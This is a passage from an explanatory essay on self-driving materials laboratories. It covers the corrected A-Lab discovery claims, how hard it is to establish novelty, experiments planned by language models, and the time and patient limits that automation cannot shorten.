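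These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this criterion because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, and because the disordered version is often already known.

A-Lab's team and the critics also still disagree about some of the scans. The team says that a satisfactory fit requires the target in all 36 cases, whereas the critics had found that known compounds could explain many of the same patterns. The correction supports the claim that A-Lab can often make a compound of the intended composition and basic structure. In it, the team withdraws the claim of 41 discoveries and doesn't say how many of the compounds, if any, were new to science. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories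 for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review published after the critique, still credits A-Lab with "41 new compounds".

Later projects have added human checks. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), A-Lab prepared 1,035 samples, software identified the products, and experts reviewed the results. The robots could not recover 26 samples as powder, and the researchers excluded 9 more because the analysis was poor. Losing this 3.4% of the samples matters little here, but a similar loss could bias a study of melting if the samples that melted were the ones that stuck to their containers. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) used 240 syntheses, and a specialist compared the automated interpretation of each with alternatives.

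Novelty is still hard to establish. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports making 7 of 16 predicted compounds and different crystal forms of two others. Of these nine, three were nearly identical to compounds already listed as made, and three more resembled known structures that the Materials Project had wrongly marked as theoretical. For one of the remaining three, the team found an earlier paper that reported making it. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which attempted 34 predicted materials, warns that a compound missing from the main database of crystal structures may still be in the literature. Running more syntheses would not solve this, because the record of earlier syntheses is in old papers.

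### Laboratories directed by language models

Language models now plan some physical experiments, but a quick success is not enough to show that they plan them well. Haozhe Wang's team at Duke University used AI to choose the conditions for growing a very thin semiconductor. According to China Science Daily (2026), the material grew on the first attempt, though students had expected to need several more months of trials.

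This is encouraging, but it compares one success with a forecast. An ordinary recipe would also have a 30% chance of succeeding at the first attempt if such recipes worked as often as A-Lab's did. A better test would run AI-chosen and human-chosen conditions several times each, in random order, in the same furnace. Wang says that people remain important in the process and that it is not a fully closed loop.

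In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents develop the robot skills for a new experiment, while researchers set the goals and approved the plans. The robots carried out 19 stages to make tiny semiconductor crystals called quantum dots in 96 wells, which they kept at 60 °C for eight hours. The demonstration was one complete experiment that tested different acidities and ingredients. A single plate can show that the robots can do the work, but not whether the same pattern would appear on a second plate with the wells rearranged. The temperature record also has gaps, where it shows only the incubator's set temperature.

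AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns requests in ordinary language into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World reports that its self-checks catch errors before the instructions reach the hardware. This can prevent wasted samples and damaged equipment. But a plan that puts every control in an outer column is still a valid set of instructions, so catching that design fault would require a separate check.

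*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) has stronger evidence for a new compound, Ba₃PtO₅, because the researchers examined a single crystal. They got the crystals by accident when they cleaned a platinum container with acid and left it undisturbed until the acid evaporated. A robot that emptied the container on schedule would probably have thrown them away.

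### What robots do not shorten

Although A-Lab is automated, its samples still take hours to heat. Szymanski and colleagues say that heating samples for longer than four hours could make them purer, but each furnace would then process fewer batches. More furnaces would allow the lab to process more samples per day, but would not make any one reaction faster.

The same applies to people. Following 50,000 women for one year gives as many years of observation as following 5,000 for ten, but it shows only what happens in the first year. In the hormone trial, robots could have processed the blood samples faster, but researchers would still have had to follow the women for years.

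The number of available patients also limits what automation can achieve. If a disease affects 200 known people, a robot can run a million tests on their cells, but a trial can still enrol at most 200 of them. A laboratory could use the tests to choose a better treatment for the trial, which would make each patient's participation more valuable.

Automation helps with one-time events only if it is ready in time. The Perseverance rover on Mars carries PIXL, an instrument that measures the chemical composition of rocks. Xu and colleagues describe how PIXL detects interesting points as the data arrive and measures them for longer. Scientists may never get another chance to measure the same rock once the rover has driven away.
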